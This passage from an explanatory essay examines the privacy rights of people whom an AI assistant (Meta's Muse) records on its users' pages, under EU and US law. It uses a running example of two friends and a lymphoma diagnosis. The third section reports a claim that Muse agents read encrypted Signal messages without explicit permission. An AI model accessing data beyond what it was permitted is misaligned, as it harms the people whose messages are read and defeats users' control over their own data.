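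Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch three days later. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) gives the terms:

- Only adults may use Muse.
- Meta does not train its models on interactions that contain private messages, such as emails or Instagram direct messages.
- As in the United States, it may train on other interactions unless the user opts out. Opting out also covers earlier interactions in any future training.

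Excluding private messages protects contacts without Joan having to change a setting. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when Joan describes Farah's illness in her own words, because she has not shared a private message. The Irish regulator has separately warned companies not to train on health data unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and that warning may cover this case.

The statement covers only training. An assistant that doesn't train on Farah's messages can still read them and write her diagnosis on a page. The Irish regulator has said it will keep assessing other data protection issues with agents, and the pages are an obvious candidate.

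User controls may also work less well than the terms suggest. In *Meta launches Muse in the EU*, Hutchinson (2026) objects that they are of little use to people who don't understand them. He also cites a Reuters report that Muse agents had read encrypted messages in other apps, such as Signal, without explicit permission. Farah might choose Signal so that only she and Joan can read her messages. Encryption protects a message on its way to Joan's device, but it can't stop an assistant from reading it after it arrives.

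### The United States

Farah would have fewer rights in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. The federal rules on medical privacy bind hospitals and insurers, but not a friend's assistant. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but Farah can't use that power herself to get a copy of her page.

Some states give residents rights over their data, and California's privacy law is the best known. Californians can ask a large company what it has collected about them and to correct errors, whether or not they have an account. Loomba and Leong add that the law covers inferences a company uses to build a profile. The right to deletion is narrower because it applies only to information the company collected *from* the person. Most of a contact's page comes from somebody else, so a contact in California, such as Farah if she lived there, might be able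 to see and correct the page but not have it erased.

American courts have heard a similar complaint about email. In *Matera v. Google*, people without Gmail accounts sued Google for scanning, for ad targeting, the messages they sent to Gmail users. Google settled and agreed to stop scanning incoming mail for that purpose before users could open it. The settlement doesn't bind other courts, and an assistant that reads delivered mail at the recipient's request is easier to defend.

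The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, has criticised Muse in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, a published analysis rather than a formal complaint to a regulator. EPIC questions whether Muse is another way for Meta to gather as much personal data as possible, and warns that the word "agent" may lead people to think the software has a duty to act in its user's interest, when it has none. The user's contacts are in a worse position, since the software isn't even presented as working for them.

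A year earlier, in October 2025, EPIC sent the FTC a formal request about Meta's plan to use conversations with its chatbot for advertising. The letter relied on the order that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That order requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of any "new or modified" practice, document its safeguards, and have an independent assessor review its privacy programme every two years. EPIC argued that the plan needed a full assessment because conversations reveal personal relationships and other intimate matters. In the press release, EPIC and its allies asked the FTC to suspend the programme while it investigated and to tighten the order.

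The same argument applies well to Muse, a new product that records relationships on purpose. Under the order, the FTC could learn how Meta weighed contacts' interests before the launch, but the order would not entitle the contacts themselves to that information.

### Asking about a page nobody has mentioned

People object when they can see what a company has done with their data. Public Citizen's *Meta Must Put Consent Before AI Data Collection* (August 2026), a letter from campaign groups, describes an earlier Meta image generator, also called Muse. It let users make AI pictures of anyone with a public Instagram account who had not opted out, and Meta withdrew it after a public backlash. A page on Farah is unlikely to provoke a backlash, because she never sees it.

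Farah can't ask Meta to delete her from Joan's graph if she doesn't know the graph exists. She could write to every provider and ask whether any of its users keeps a page on her. To answer, Meta would have to search millions of private machines for someone who may appear as "Farah", "F" or "my friend from university". If Meta said yes, it would also reveal something about the friend who wrote about her.

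Automatic notice would avoid the need to ask, but it could be dangerous. If a woman leaves a violent partner and her assistant keeps a page on him, the notice would reveal to him that she was keeping a record. Access requests carry a similar risk, since he could use one to find out what she and her friends know. A provider would have to check who was asking and leave out anything that revealed a user's plans.

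Encryption makes this conflict worse. If only Joan held the key, as in Meta's planned confidential version of Muse, Meta could not find, correct or delete Farah's page. The GDPR relaxes several of these rights when a company can show that it can't identify the person in its data. Strong encryption could therefore protect contacts from Meta's staff but leave them with nobody to ask for access, correction or deletion.

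A provider could get around this by having the assistant do the checking. Farah would add her phone number and email address to a list of people who object, without needing to know who kept a page on her. Inside the encrypted machine, Joan's assistant would compare the list with its pages and remove whatever the objection covered, without telling Meta or Farah whether it had found anything. The list itself would be sensitive, though, and the law would still apply to it if the entries were turned into codes, as WhatsApp discovered. The check would also miss any page that didn't include her phone number or email address.

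### Joan's right to remember her own life

Joan has a serious claim too, because Farah has been her friend since university and a page about Farah is partly a record of Joan's own life. Few people would think Farah should be able to make Joan burn a diary or cut Farah out of old photographs. For someone whose memory is failing, a record of who people are and what they have done together could be the most valuable thing an assistant keeps.

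Unlike an assistant's page, a diary contains only what Joan chooses to write, has no headings set by a company, and isn't used to answer strangers' emails. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's website for AI policy, points out that when a user dies or becomes incapacitated, relatives may read the assistant's records, including sensitive information about other people. A diary can expose people in the same way, but it seldom has an up-to-date entry on everybody the writer knew.

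The essay suggests automatically deleting conversation histories after, for instance, three months, but a single time limit would also erase facts like Ruth's allergy. A better rule would depend on the kind of entry. Joan has the strongest claim to what she wrote and to events she took part in, such as a holiday with Farah. Farah has the stronger claim over what an assistant worked out about parts of her life that don't involve Joan, and over any use that serves the provider, such as training.

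The lymphoma is a hard case, because Farah told Joan about it and Joan needs to remember it to be a good friend. If Farah objected, the assistant could remove the diagnosis from the page but leave the original message. Joan could still find the message by searching, but she would lose the reminder to ask how Tuesday went unless she wrote one herself.
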